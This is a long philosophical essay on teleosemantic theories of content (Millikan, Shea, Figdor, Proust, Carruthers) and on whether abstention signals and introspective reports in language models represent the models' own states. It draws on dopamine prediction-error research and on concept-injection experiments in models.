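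The word filter looks like a bacterium in this respect. The description "it blocks questions with rare words" is enough to predict everything it will do. Giving its signal the content "this answer is wrong" predicts nothing more about its behaviour, but it helps explain why the score went up and why the engineer kept the program. It also means that ten of the 40 firings count as mistakes. Artiga, who defends granting content to very simple systems, can point to explanations of this kind. Someone who sides with Burge will say that "the filter blocks rare words, and rare words often go with errors" explains the same facts without attributing any content to the filter.

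Other defenders of the approach set stricter requirements instead. Peter Schulte requires sensory signals to come from a system with constancy mechanisms, which keep the signal tracking the same thing as the cues change, as when we see a coin as round from any angle. Patrick Butlin requires the consumer to have one process that generates behaviour and a separate one that fits it to the circumstances. The filter fails both tests, and so does a gate that responds only to obscurity. A signal that rose for unreliable answers, whether the cause was an obscure name, a long multiplication or a misleading premise, would come much closer to meeting Schulte's requirement.

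## Shea's view that a signal can represent an error in another signal

On Millikan's theory, a signal gets its content from whatever explains its consumer's past successes. Nicholas Shea objected in 2007 that a signal's truth then explains too little about why its consumer succeeds. Suppose John wants a beer and gets one from the fridge. He succeeds partly because he correctly believed there was beer in the fridge. But if having this belief just is being in a state that leads to success when there is beer in the fridge, the explanation seems to be that John succeeded because he was in a state that leads to success. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, traces the worry to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and reports that Shea compared this kind of explanation to one given by the doctor in Molière's play, who says a drug sends people to sleep because of its "dormitive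 virtue".

### The input condition

Shea allows that John's true belief explains something, since citing it rules out luck, for instance, or somebody else fetching the beer. But he argues that on Millikan's theory, citing the belief only places John's action in a class of actions that have succeeded, and does not explain why true beliefs lead to success. Millikan replied the same year, agreeing that citing a true belief excludes other causes but denying that it explains as little as Shea claims. Artiga finds it hard to see how to settle the disagreement, and grants Shea the point for the sake of argument.

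Shea's remedy is to add a condition on how the signal relates to the world before anyone uses it. A signal R carries correlational information about a condition C if, within some region of space and time and for a common natural reason,

chance(C | R occurs) > chance(C | R does not occur)

The "common natural reason", often a causal link, is there to exclude coincidences. Shea called the resulting theory infotel-semantics. On this theory, R represents C if:

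1. R belongs to a range of signals through which a producer and a consumer cooperate.
2. R carries correlational information about C.
3. The evolutionary explanation of why the system exists mentions that R carried this information.
4. C is the condition, specific to R, that explains the success of the behaviour R prompts.

Most of this is Millikan's. The second condition is new, and because it doesn't mention success, Shea thinks it breaks the circle.

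Artiga doubts that correlation is a strong enough relation to explain why acting on a signal succeeds. The low calls of fin whales raise the chance of many things, including the breeding season, a male nearby and water free of ice. Male *Photinus* fireflies look for the flash of a willing female, but predatory fireflies of another species imitate the flash and eat the males it attracts. The brain state that a flash sets off therefore carries information about both a mate and a predator, so the information alone can't explain why approaching the flash is beneficial. Correlations also belong to types of signal, so false signals of a type carry the same information as true ones.

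The last point can be answered, because the correlation explains why responding to signals of this type is a good policy, and the presence of a female explains why it worked on this occasion. A harder case is a dance that a bee performs only once, for nectar at a new distance where there is none. That dance and nectar at that distance have never occurred together, so the dance seems to have no content and therefore can't be false. The natural fix is to apply the information requirement to the whole family of dances rather than to each dance. Activations in a network need the same fix, since the activation along a direction can take so many values that a particular one may occur only once.

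Artiga also argues that Millikan's theory never needed the extra condition, because it defines content by past successes, whereas the success we want to explain is a present one. Biologists similarly distinguish an adaptation, which past selection produced, from a trait that is adaptive now. Elephants' tusks, for example, are an adaptation, but ivory hunters have made them a liability. Content also depends on much besides success, including a producer and a consumer that evolved to cooperate. A new bee dance can be true even if no dance with that content has succeeded before. Shea had anticipated this appeal to past successes. He held that it shows only that the present case resembles the earlier ones, not why acting on the signal worked in any of them.

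Artiga seems to be right that there is strictly no circle. A better reason for the input condition is that it excludes signals that have no connection with what they supposedly represent, such as the signal from the abstention gate that fires at random. Errors are no more common when the gate fires than when it doesn't, so on Shea's theory its signal doesn't mean that the answer is wrong. Millikan's theory can exclude the signal too, through the producer's function, so the two theories differ less over whether it represents an error than over which part of the theory should require a connection with errors.

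### Task functions and the correlations a system exploits

Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives a more general theory, which starts from a system's task functions. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and that natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival has stabilised. Design can also supply a task function. For example, reaching food is a task function of a rat that gets to the same food from many starting points because doing so has fed it before.

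Shea then asks how the system manages this. Some internal states correlate with things in the world. For example, a state that guides the hand may correlate with the position of a cup. In other cases, relations among internal states match relations among things in the world, which Shea calls a structural correspondence. Each place cell in a rat's brain fires when the rat is in a particular spot, and the links between the cells can mirror the layout of the spots. In Shea's summary, content comes from the correlations and structural correspondences that figure in unmediated causal explanations of what the system does.

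Shea uses the word "unmediated" for the same purpose as Millikan uses the least detailed explanation of success. The state that guides the hand also correlates with a pattern of light on the retina. But that correlation helps to explain successful reaching only because the light pattern correlates with the position of the cup, so the state represents the cup. An accurate state helps to explain why the hand reaches the cup, and an inaccurate one helps to explain why it misses. Shea relies on both kinds of explanation, and gives the example of people with delusions, whose lives go badly partly because they radically misrepresent the world.

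Shea's view is a consumer semantics only in a loose sense. His definition does not require a separate consumer with its own function, since the task functions belong to the whole system, and correlations on the input side matter in their own right. But a correlation can explain what the system does only if some later process responds to it, so the way a state is used determines which of its many correlations fixes its content. This suits a transformer, where any later layer may respond to a direction and there may be no single consumer.

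Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, suspects that Shea's theory depends on the interests of whoever is explaining. Egan holds that the computations inside a system are objective, but that the content we assign to them is only a gloss, added because it is useful to us. Shea concedes that a theory based on explanation invites this reaction, but replies that causal explanation is used throughout the sciences. If so, content is no more suspect than much else in science. But "the model abstained because the subject was obscure" is also a causal explanation, so what an abstention signal represents, on Shea's theory, depends heavily on which explanations count as unmediated.

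### Reward prediction errors

Shea had already applied his approach to a signal that seems to concern another representation. Shea's *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), which first appeared online in 2012, is about a method of learning from rewards. The learner stores an expected reward for each action and corrects it after each outcome:

error = reward received − expected reward

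new expected reward = old expected reward + rate × error

Suppose an animal expects 0.6 units of juice, on average, from pressing a lever. It presses and receives 1 unit, so the error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A learning rate between 0 and 1 determines how far a single outcome moves the expectation. With a rate of 0.1, the new expectation is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64. If the animal had received nothing, the error would have been −0.6 and the new expectation 0.54. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* emphasises that the same reward produces a positive error after a small prediction and a negative one after a large prediction. If the animal had expected 1.5 units, for example, receiving 1 unit would have produced an error of −0.5.

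The method came from computer science, and its inventors did not mean it as a theory of the brain. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys that had learned to expect juice about a second after a cue such as a light or a sound. When juice arrived without the cue, the neurons fired in a burst. When the cue came first, they fired in a burst at the cue and did not respond to the juice. When the cue came but no juice followed, their firing dropped below its usual level at the moment the juice was due. Neurons that simply registered reward would have responded to the expected juice as well. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, call the match between these recordings and the learning theory's prediction errors exceptional. The monkeys did not have to do anything to get the juice, but the same kind of rule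 also covers Shea's model, in which the expectations are tied to actions the animal chooses.

### When a signal is about another signal's content

A state can be about a representation without being about its content. "This map is on yellow paper" is about the map only as an object, while "this map puts the bridge too far north" is about what the map represents. Shea counts a state M as a metarepresentation when what makes M correct, or what would satisfy it if it is a command, concerns the content of another representation: "A representational property must figure in M's correctness condition or satisfaction condition."

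The prediction error passes this test. Even if the reward stays at 1 unit, the correct signal changes with the stored expectation. It is 0.4 when the expectation is 0.6, but 0.1 when the expectation is 0.9, so a signal of 0.4 would be too high in the second case. The juice is the same in both cases, and only what the animal's own state represents about it has changed.

Like the call of Millikan's hen, the signal has both descriptive and directive content. It describes the represented average reward for this action as differing from the current feedback by a certain amount, and it directs a proportional revision of that representation, up or down. The descriptive content meets both of Shea's earlier requirements. The signal correlates with the gap between expectation and feedback, and updating the expectation succeeds because the gap exists and the signal gives its size.

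An animal can have such a signal without having a concept of representation. The signal is a single quantity, with no part that stands for "representation" or "differs". Its correctness condition depends on what it correlates with and how the system uses it, so a rat can have the signal without any idea that it has expectations. Researchers have found prediction error signals in rodents and perhaps in insects. Proust (2019), by contrast, holds that metarepresenting requires concepts, such as a concept of oneself.

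Strictly, the signal represents a mismatch between two contents, and such mismatches reveal a mistaken expectation only when their average over many trials is not zero. Suppose the lever gives 1 unit on 60 per cent of presses and nothing on the rest. An expectation of 0.6 is then exactly right as an average, but every press still produces an error, which is +0.4 on 60 per cent of presses and −0.6 on the other 40 per cent. These errors average to zero over time. If the signal meant that the stored average was wrong, it would be false every time. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes the signal as indicating the inaccuracy of the stored estimate, which is looser than Shea's wording.

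### Could the signal be about the reward alone?

A sceptic could describe the same signal without mentioning the animal's expectations, for example as "this reward was 0.4 units above the lever's average". That content is about the lever and the juice. It agrees with Shea's whenever the animal's stored expectation matches the true average, so the two differ only when the animal has not yet learned that average.

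Suppose the lever pays out on 80 per cent of presses while the stored expectation is still 0.6. The signals are +0.4 on 80 per cent of presses and −0.6 on the rest, so they average 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20. With a rate of 0.1, each press raises the expectation by 0.02 on average. A signal that correctly gave the difference between the reward and the lever's true average would be +0.2 on 80 per cent of presses and −0.8 on the rest, which averages zero. The stored expectation would then drift up and down without steadily approaching 0.8. So the learner succeeds because the signal depends on what the stored expectation represents, even when that expectation is mistaken, and the content the sceptic proposes can't explain this.

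A better first-order reading treats the expectation as part of a compound signal, much as we could treat a prepared answer and a warning together as meaning "not Lyon". The expectation contributes 0.6, the error adds 0.4, and together they mean that the reward was 1 unit. This reading has the same correctness condition as Shea's content, so the criterion alone does not rule it out. But the way the signal is used counts against it. The animal already has a state that represents the 1 unit it received, and gains nothing from a second one. The updating process changes the expectation, and the right amount of change depends on the gap between the expectation and the reward. This is a good reason to take the signal to be about the expectation.

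The sceptic could also say that the signal concerns only physical quantities, such as two levels of neural activity, in which case it would be like the remark about yellow paper. But a brain may store an expectation in the strength of connections and register juice as a burst of firing. The two then differ by 0.4 only in the amount of reward they stand for, not in any single physical quantity.

Sebastián and Artiga describe Shea as requiring that a state represent its target *as* a representation. They point out that this presupposes some account of what makes anything a representation. Correlation alone doesn't supply one, which is part of their case against purely informational theories. Shea has such an account, but anyone who doubts that the stored expectation has content will also doubt that there is a metarepresentation.

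### Evaluations instead of representations

In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Carrie Figdor accepts that prediction errors are about something but denies that they represent it. The paper concerns predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on only the part it failed to predict. On Figdor's view, the signals that carry this part, the prediction errors, evaluate the system's predictions. Unlike a belief, which is supposed to match the world and sometimes fails to, a prediction error is supposed to encode a failure to match. Figdor makes several objections to Shea's account, some better than others.

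The first is that truth and falsity are too coarse. A prediction can be slightly off or wildly wrong, in either direction, and Figdor thinks that on Shea's view the signal would represent all of these as equally false. She prefers to call an error signal too pessimistic when it exaggerates the discrepancy and too optimistic when it understates it. If the signal exaggerates how far a reaching hand is off target, the person overcorrects. But Shea's descriptive content includes the size and direction of the difference. A signal of 0.4 when the true difference is 0.1 is wrong by 0.3, as a thermometer can read three degrees too high. Because representations of quantities can be wrong by degrees, these differences do not require a new kind of state.

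Figdor's second objection is that a system using predictive coding sends an error signal only when there is an error, never to confirm that a prediction was correct, so the signal would be an incomplete report on predictions. This has some force against a signal that is absent when there is no error, but less against dopamine neurons, which fire at a background rate all the time. When a fully predicted reward arrives, the neurons keep firing at this rate and the expectation doesn't change, so the background rate indicates zero error.

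Figdor also objects to the claim that an error signal has directive content. The receiving system may give the signal little weight, for instance when poor visibility makes it unreliable, and may not revise anything. Figdor finds it unclear how to understand an optional command. But in Shea's simple model the revision always follows, scaled by the learning rate, and in general a command is still a command if the receiver ignores it.

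Even if Figdor is right, this has limited consequences for whether a signal is about the model itself. An evaluation of a system's own predictions is still about those predictions, and Figdor counts it as a state that has content and can go wrong. If a direction in a language model were an evaluation of the answer the model is preparing, it would be about the model's own state, though it would not be a metarepresentation as the term is used here.

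How far Shea's argument extends beyond dopamine is a separate question. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* notes that the dopamine signals are established, while the layered predictions that predictive coding describes are still hypothetical. The dopamine system is also much simpler, since it stores one expected value for each action and has no model of what causes what.

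### Mental effort and the feeling of reliability

The philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees with Shea that metarepresentation does not need concepts of the mental, but criticises Shea's examples. He thinks the most plausible examples are appraisals of the value of mental effort. Someone who starts to multiply two long numbers in their head may sense that it isn't worth the trouble and reach for a calculator. The example is attractive because the appraisal is of a mental process and bears directly on a decision, whereas a dopamine signal may only adjust a stored number.

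It is less clear that the appraisal meets Shea's 2014 criterion. Effort may depend on how long a process takes or how much attention it uses, and neither is a fact about content. An animal could learn to avoid effortful thinking as it learns to avoid steep hills, without representing what its thoughts are about. Prediction errors meet the criterion more clearly, because whether they are correct depends on what another state represents. That feature is more useful for judging a warning about an answer, since whether an answer is wrong depends on its content.

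Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, proposes another example, one much closer to a signal that makes a model abstain or hedge. When people draw a conclusion, Shea suggests, they have a feeling of how reliable the step is. Compare two arguments about a card:

- If it is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top. So it is red at the bottom.
- If it is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom. So it is not blue at the top.

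Both inferences are valid, but most people make the first more easily. Shea thinks the first comes with a stronger feeling of reliability, which affects how confident people are in the conclusion and whether they stop to reconsider.

Shea's proposal is a hypothesis modelled on feelings that psychologists have studied more directly. In one kind of experiment, people watch a cloud of moving dots, judge whether most are moving left or right, and rate their confidence. Their confidence is a broadly reliable guide to their accuracy, and it affects whether they will pay for more information. Interfering with the brain mechanisms involved can change the confidence they report. Another well-studied feeling is the sense that an answer is right, which depends largely on how easily the answer came. For example, when people are told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, that the bat costs $1 more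 than the ball, and are asked the price of the ball, "ten cents" comes to mind quickly and feels right, but the correct answer is five cents.

Shea gives the feeling of reliability the correctness condition "this transition is reliable", meaning that the conclusion is likely to be correct if the premises are. He argues, as before, that the feeling correlates with reliability, loosely but well enough to be useful, and that people rely on it because of this correlation. The cue for the feeling may be only ease, but the feeling represents reliability, since ease alone would be no reason to trust a conclusion. A student who learns to distrust easy answers in a multiple-choice test relies less on the feeling, but it still represents reliability.

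The criterion is wider here than in 2014 and now covers states whose correctness concerns "a contentful feature of a mental representation or a cognitive process". Reliability qualifies because it depends on whether premises and conclusions are true, but it belongs to a pattern of inference rather than to a single conclusion. A reliable step can lead from false premises to a false conclusion, and a person can have a strong feeling of reliability about the step while doubting the result.

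### What a direction in a transformer would need

On Shea's view, a direction must meet several conditions to represent an error in a model's prepared answer. First, there must be a first-order representation for it to be about. An early activation that makes the word "Lyon" more likely, for example, represents a painter's birthplace only if its correlation with birthplaces helps explain how the model performs some task, such as answering questions correctly.

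The direction must also carry information about how that content compares with the facts. In Shea's weak sense, it does so if wrong answers are more likely when the signal is high than when it is low, for a common natural reason. A signal that responds only to obscure subjects can meet this standard. The prediction error meets a stricter one, because changing the expectation changes the signal even when the reward stays the same. The equivalent test for a model is to steer its prepared answer from "Lyon" to "Dijon". If the signal falls in such cases across many questions, and the fall is due to the changed answer rather than a side effect of steering, the signal carries information about the content of the answer and not just about the kind of question. Shea's definition of information does not require this, but the comparison with prediction errors depends on it.

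Finally, later layers must use the signal in a way that succeeds because the prepared answer is wrong. If a subject's obscurity explains this success only because answers about obscure subjects tend to be wrong, then obscurity's role in the explanation is mediated, and Shea's 2018 theory gives the signal the content that the answer is wrong. Even a signal triggered by obscurity alone could therefore be a metarepresentation on Shea's theory, as it could on Millikan's.

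The comparison with dopamine is imperfect because a prediction error compares an expectation with a reward that has arrived. A model about to answer "Lyon" has no confirmed birthplace to compare with its answer, and if it had one, it could simply give that instead. A warning must therefore rest on indirect evidence, such as how strongly other towns compete with Lyon or how well the answer fits with other things the model represents. The feeling of reliability is a better comparison in this respect, since it also predicts errors from cues such as ease.

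The other difference is that the prediction error revises the first-order state. It changes the expectation from 0.6 to 0.64, and the animal's next choice starts from the new value. An abstention signal, however, may leave the prepared answer unchanged, so that the model replies "I don't know" but says "Lyon" if the user insists on a guess. Shea's criterion doesn't require revision, because it concerns only what makes the signal correct or satisfies it. But revision was the best reason for taking the dopamine signal to be about the expectation, rather than treating the two together as a compound signal about the juice.

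A thermostat computes the difference between its setting and the room's temperature, and uses the result to heat the room without changing the setting. "The room is three degrees below 20" describes that signal well enough, with the setting supplying the 20. A signal that only blocks an answer can likewise be read as a claim about the painter. Hedging gives somewhat more support to a metarepresentational reading if the signal lowers the model's reliance on "Lyon" wherever the model would otherwise use that answer, as a feeling of unreliability lowers a person's confidence in a conclusion. A circuit that changed the answer state in proportion to that state's error would come closest to Shea's original case.

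## The view that self-regulation needs no representation of one's own states

A thermostat keeps a room warm without representing anything about itself, and much of what animals and language models do to manage their own performance may work the same way. On deflationary accounts, a system can predict its own errors, skip hard tasks and do better as a result without needing a state about its own states. If these accounts are right, a model could learn when to say "I don't know" using only signals about things other than itself, such as painters, questions and points.

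### Predicting success from how the processing goes

People often feel that they know a name before they can recall it. In the blog post *How does metacognition work?*, the philosopher Joëlle Proust explains this feeling with a "vehicle theory", on which the search itself provides clues to whether it will succeed. The feeling can't depend on the name, because the person hasn't found it yet, and wrong fragments of a name can also produce a strong feeling. Recordings from single cells in rats suggest that the clues are how soon the neural activity starts, how intense it is and how coherent it stays. The brain learns which clues have gone with success and turns them into a feeling, without inspecting any content.

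Such monitoring seems to come before the ability to report it. Proust describes a study with Paulus and Sodian in which three-and-a-half-year-olds learned to pair animals with objects. When the children rated their confidence on a row of five smileys, their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten. But they looked longer at the confident smileys when they had answered correctly. This is hard to explain if monitoring consists in attributing knowledge to oneself.

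In adults, the feeling of confidence is also separate from the decision it informs. When the payoffs in a memory test change, people change how often they decline to answer, but their relative confidence in the items stays the same. A model would show the same pattern if it kept its warning signal and changed only its response when the penalty for errors fell.

This conflicts with Millikan and Shea less than it seems to, since both let a signal's cue differ from its content. The timing and coherence of the activity are the cue for the feeling of knowing a name, but the feeling is accurate only if the search will turn up the right name, and whether a name is right depends on its content. Proust doesn't call the feeling a metarepresentation because she uses the word more strictly, so that part of the disagreement is verbal. The vehicle theory is still useful because it implies that a signal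 could be about whether "Lyon" is right even if the mechanism producing it responded only to how firmly the layers had settled on "Lyon".

### Uncertainty about the world

Peter Carruthers explains animals' cautious choices without assuming that the animals monitor their own states. The basic explanation needs only ordinary learning from rewards. Suppose a monkey earns one pellet for correctly classing a field of dots as sparse or dense, nothing for a mistake, and an average of 0.6 pellets for skipping. When the dots look clearly sparse, answering "sparse" earns an average of 0.95 pellets. When they look halfway between sparse and dense, either answer earns an average of 0.5. A monkey that has learned these values will skip the halfway displays, and the states that lead it to do so are all about dots and pellets.

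According to Proust, Carruthers and Ritchie asked in 2012 whether uncertainty feels bad because of the chance of being wrong or the chance of missing a reward. Carruthers has since added an attitude of "basic questioning". A starving bee wants to know where the nectar is, and this directly makes it search, without the bee representing its own ignorance. Proust points out that Carruthers now accepts that information can be rewarding in itself, since animals will give up some food to learn sooner whether food is coming. This seems a smaller concession than Proust suggests, because the animal's question is still about food.

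Carruthers also argues that if predicting and correcting one's own activity were enough for metacognition, the system that controls our limbs would have it too. Proust replies that metacognition controls activities that aim at information, such as remembering, and works through feelings that a person can follow or ignore. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, raises a similar worry about definitions of introspection that require only self-monitoring for the control of behaviour. A heating system monitors itself for that purpose when its thermostats exchange readings and report to the owner's phone, but nobody thinks it introspects. A consumer theorist can agree, because introspecting requires much more than having a signal about one's own state.

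Proust's best evidence against Carruthers is an experiment by Kepecs and Mainen in which rats judged which of two odours dominated a mixture and then had to wait several seconds for a reward. The rats could give up and start a new trial at any time, so how long they waited showed how confident they were. Even for the same mixture, their confidence differed between right and wrong choices. About a fifth of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex predicted whether the choice was right. Proust concludes that the rats weren't just responding to a stimulus with a learned value.

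That conclusion is correct, but the rat could still be responding to how the stimulus seemed. Suppose the mixture is 55 per cent odour A, and that on different trials it smells to the rat like 45, 55 or 65 per cent. At 45 the rat wrongly chooses B, and the percept is 5 points from the 50 per cent boundary. At 55 and 65 it rightly chooses A, and the percepts are 5 and 15 points from the boundary, or 10 on average. A rat that waits longer when one odour seems to dominate more clearly will therefore wait longer on average after right choices, even though the mixture is the same. The same kind of explanation could apply to infants who search longer for a hidden toy after pointing to the correct box, since a stronger memory would help them both point correctly and keep searching.

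A mistaken choice would distinguish the two accounts more clearly. Suppose the rat smells a mixture that is 65 per cent A but goes to the port for B by mistake. It should wait a long time if its waiting depends on the strength of the smell, but only a short time if it depends on a signal about the choice. Even then, Carruthers could say that the rat gives up because it expects no reward at B.

### Dim light or poor eyesight

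In the comments on Proust's post, a reader makes the same point using darkness as an example. Seeing that a room is dark makes people slow down or turn on a light, much as a feeling of uncertainty might. The reader asks what evidence could show whether the experience is about how good the light is or how well people can see. Proust answers that people can learn to reach for the switch in the dark without estimating their chance of misperceiving anything, and expects neuroscientists to find out which procedure a brain uses. The reader replies that there will always be several ways to read evaluation into a system as complex as a brain.

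More evidence alone may not settle whether a system is responding to its own representation or to the thing represented. An animal that calls out whenever it sees red responds to red things through its own representation of red. It isn't obvious what further fact would make the call a response to the representation instead.

On consumer theories, a signal's content depends on what the response it prompts needs in order to succeed. Turning on a lamp helps when the light is poor, and putting on glasses helps when the person's eyesight is poor. A signal that leads someone to turn on the lamp but never to put on glasses is therefore about the light, even if it correlates equally well with blurred vision. But slowing down helps in both cases, so this test doesn't settle what a signal that only slows a person down is about. Abstention is more like slowing down, since it helps both when the model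 is wrong because the fact is obscure and when it has garbled a fact it had learned.

### A detector wired to a sentence

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, apply this kind of scepticism to the claim that language models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own hidden states (activations). They argue that evidence for such a capacity must meet two conditions. The task must require privileged access, so that the answer can't be worked out from the input alone, and it must require second-order computation, which uses states that represent something about other representations.

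Some published results fail the first condition. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly a model's hidden states favoured a fact it had learned over a false claim in the prompt. They sorted the scores into three bands and asked the model to predict the band. For the learned fact, Meta's Llama-3-70B was right 46 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a linear probe only on the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. The probe was right 50 per cent of the time. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the model was right 48 per cent of the time and the probe 57 per cent. A model could therefore do as well as these two did without using its later states.

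The second condition is harder to test. Singh and colleagues imagine that steering increases the norm (length) of a hidden state vector, and that a feature responding to long vectors directly raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The model's reports would be reliable, and altered activations would cause them. But the mechanism would be a detector that makes a particular sentence more likely, and it would work like any other feature detector in the network.

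They compare what is missing with reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. This standard is stricter than Shea's, which the dopamine signal meets without any description of the expectation it helps to correct.

Singh and colleagues also draw on the philosopher William Ramsey's 2007 demand that calling something a representation should explain more than calling it a reliable relay does. The bimetallic strip in an old thermostat bends as the temperature changes, and we gain little by saying that it represents the temperature unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. The norm detector fails this demand too, because "long vectors produce this sentence" already explains everything it does.

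Consumer theorists have their own reason to give the norm detector little weight. "My activations were altered" is like the earlier remark that a map is on yellow paper. Even a perfect detector of altered activations would represent the model's own state without being a metarepresentation, because its correctness wouldn't depend on what any activation represents.

### Adding a misleading prompt

Singh and colleagues devised their three-way test in response to an experiment in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, derived vectors for particular concepts from the activations of the company's Claude models, then added them to the activations during a conversation. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the strongest models in the study,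 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and injection strength, and they almost never reported a thought when none had been injected.

In such a design, "something was injected" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separate them with a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with, for example, olives and must relate everything it says to them, but nobody changes the activations. In one version of the test, the model can answer only that a thought was injected or that nothing happened, while the other version also lets it answer that someone manipulated the prompt.

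The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model answered that a thought had been injected. The three-option figures come from a conversational wording of the task.

| Model | Options | Nothing done | Vector injected | Prompt manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | two | 0.0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | two | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | two | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
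| Llama-3.1-70B | three | 11.7 | 40.2 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | three | 28.5 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | three | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

When given two options, Gemma reported an injected thought more than four times as often after a misleading prompt as after a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern with two options, but they also mistook many misleading prompts for injections. With plainer wording and three options, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and mostly answered "injected", while Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

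The conversational result for Llama-3.1-70B is less clearly a failure than Singh and colleagues suggest. With equal numbers of the three kinds of trial, 58 per cent of its "injected" answers would follow a real injection, against 33 per cent by chance, so those answers carry information about injection in Shea's weak sense. But when the model reported a manipulated prompt, the true cause was more often an injection (43 per cent) than a manipulated prompt (32 per cent). Results also varied widely between concepts.

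Singh and colleagues show that these models' reports do not reliably distinguish injection from oddity in general. They accept that a genuine monitor could lack information about the source of what it monitors. For example, a signal that meant "a thought about olives doesn't belong here" would be correct in both conditions, since the prompt also makes the model's activations represent olives, but the model might still mislabel where the thought came from. They also accept that a model could pass their test without any metarepresentation.

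### Three marks of stronger evidence

Because philosophers disagree about what makes any state a representation, Singh and colleagues don't offer a decisive criterion. They list three properties that would strengthen the case that a feature represents the model's own processing:

1. It generalizes in a way that fits its supposed content. A signal that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many relevant kinds of abnormality.
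2. Later processes use it as information about the model's processing, for instance to calibrate confidence, to hedge or to control behaviour.
3. Its supposed content can be told apart from its cue. For the norm detector, researchers would look at long vectors that nobody injected and at injections that leave the length unchanged.

The second mark is only a partial concession to Millikan and Shea, because Singh and colleagues treat use as evidence of content rather than as part of what determines it.

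The mark may also be circular. If we must know that a signal is about the model's processing before we can say that later layers use it as information about that processing, the mark can't tell us what the signal is about. Consumer theories can avoid this problem. Suppose later layers respond to a signal by relying less on "Lyon". We can measure when that response improves the model's answers without first deciding what the signal means. If it helps when "Lyon" is wrong and hurts when "Lyon" is right, regardless of how obscure the painter is, its success depends on the prepared answer. This makes the mark testable, but it also turns it into Millikan's criterion. Someone who thinks that content depends on what the producer can detect has no reason to accept that criterion.

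The third mark favours the other side. The abstention gate that fires only for obscure subjects has the second mark on Millikan's reading. It lacks the third, because it fires for obscure subjects the model knows well and doesn't fire when the model gets a familiar one wrong. Millikan would take such cases to show only which cue the gate uses, whereas Neander would take them to show what the gate represents. A signal with both marks would satisfy both philosophers, which is a good practical reason to look for one, and the experiments on abstention give some idea of whether models have it.

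### The extra step

Lindsey argues that at least some reports of injected thoughts involve more than a push towards certain words. Suppose we ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". It may naturally begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. It has not registered anything about its own state before that last word. Suppose we ask instead whether it notices an unexpected thought. Injecting a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, but has no obvious connection with the word "yes". If the model says yes after injections and no otherwise, something in it must have registered the injection first, even if only as a thought that was unusual in context.

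Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for a metacognitive representation is indirect, that the experiments don't identify one, and that the mechanism could be shallow and narrowly specialised. It could be as shallow as the norm detector, which also puts a step between the vector and the "yes". Lindsey's argument establishes that there is an intermediate state, but not what that state is about.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to Shea's criterion. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn Claude said it was an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for bread to the activations from before the word appeared, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. Whether "I meant to say that" is correct depends on what the earlier state represented, so a signal behind this answer could be a metarepresentation. The signal could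 also be first-order, because the vector may simply make "bread" seem a natural continuation of the text, leaving nothing odd to explain. Calling the word an accident may not require self-representation either, since a model continuing a conversation between strangers also has to predict when one of them will apologise for a typing error.

### What the circuits respond to

Singh and colleagues wanted evidence from inside the network. They cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) as a first step. The paper studies Gemma-3-27B, which detected some injected concepts and gave no false alarms under the standard prompt. The model still detected concepts when the prompt gave it another way to bring up the concept, and when the prompt penalised mentioning any concept. So its reports of detecting a thought weren't merely a way to mention the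 concept.

Macar and colleagues traced the detection of injected vectors to two groups of features. "Gate" features promote the answer "no" by default, and "evidence carriers" in earlier layers respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the leading gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into a normal one produced detection on up to 25.1 per cent of trials. Resetting all evidence carriers for one important gate roughly doubled its activation.

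This is a real mechanism with an identifiable consumer, and it is more complicated than the norm detector. Different concepts reach the gates through different carriers, and the researchers ruled out vector length as the explanation for which concepts the model detects. But many of the carriers look first-order. For example, one that responds to an injected "granite" vector is a feature for geological terms. The gates may simply add up signs that a topic has appeared without anything in the text to introduce it, which would be close to the general sensitivity to oddity that Singh and colleagues describe. It would be useful to test whether the gaslight prompts suppress the same gates.

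Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task that is harder to pass by saying yes. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a fixed text, or at none, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Three models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families named the right position on 54, 44 and 66 per cent of injected trials, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the positions. These results are for concepts selected because the models did well with them.

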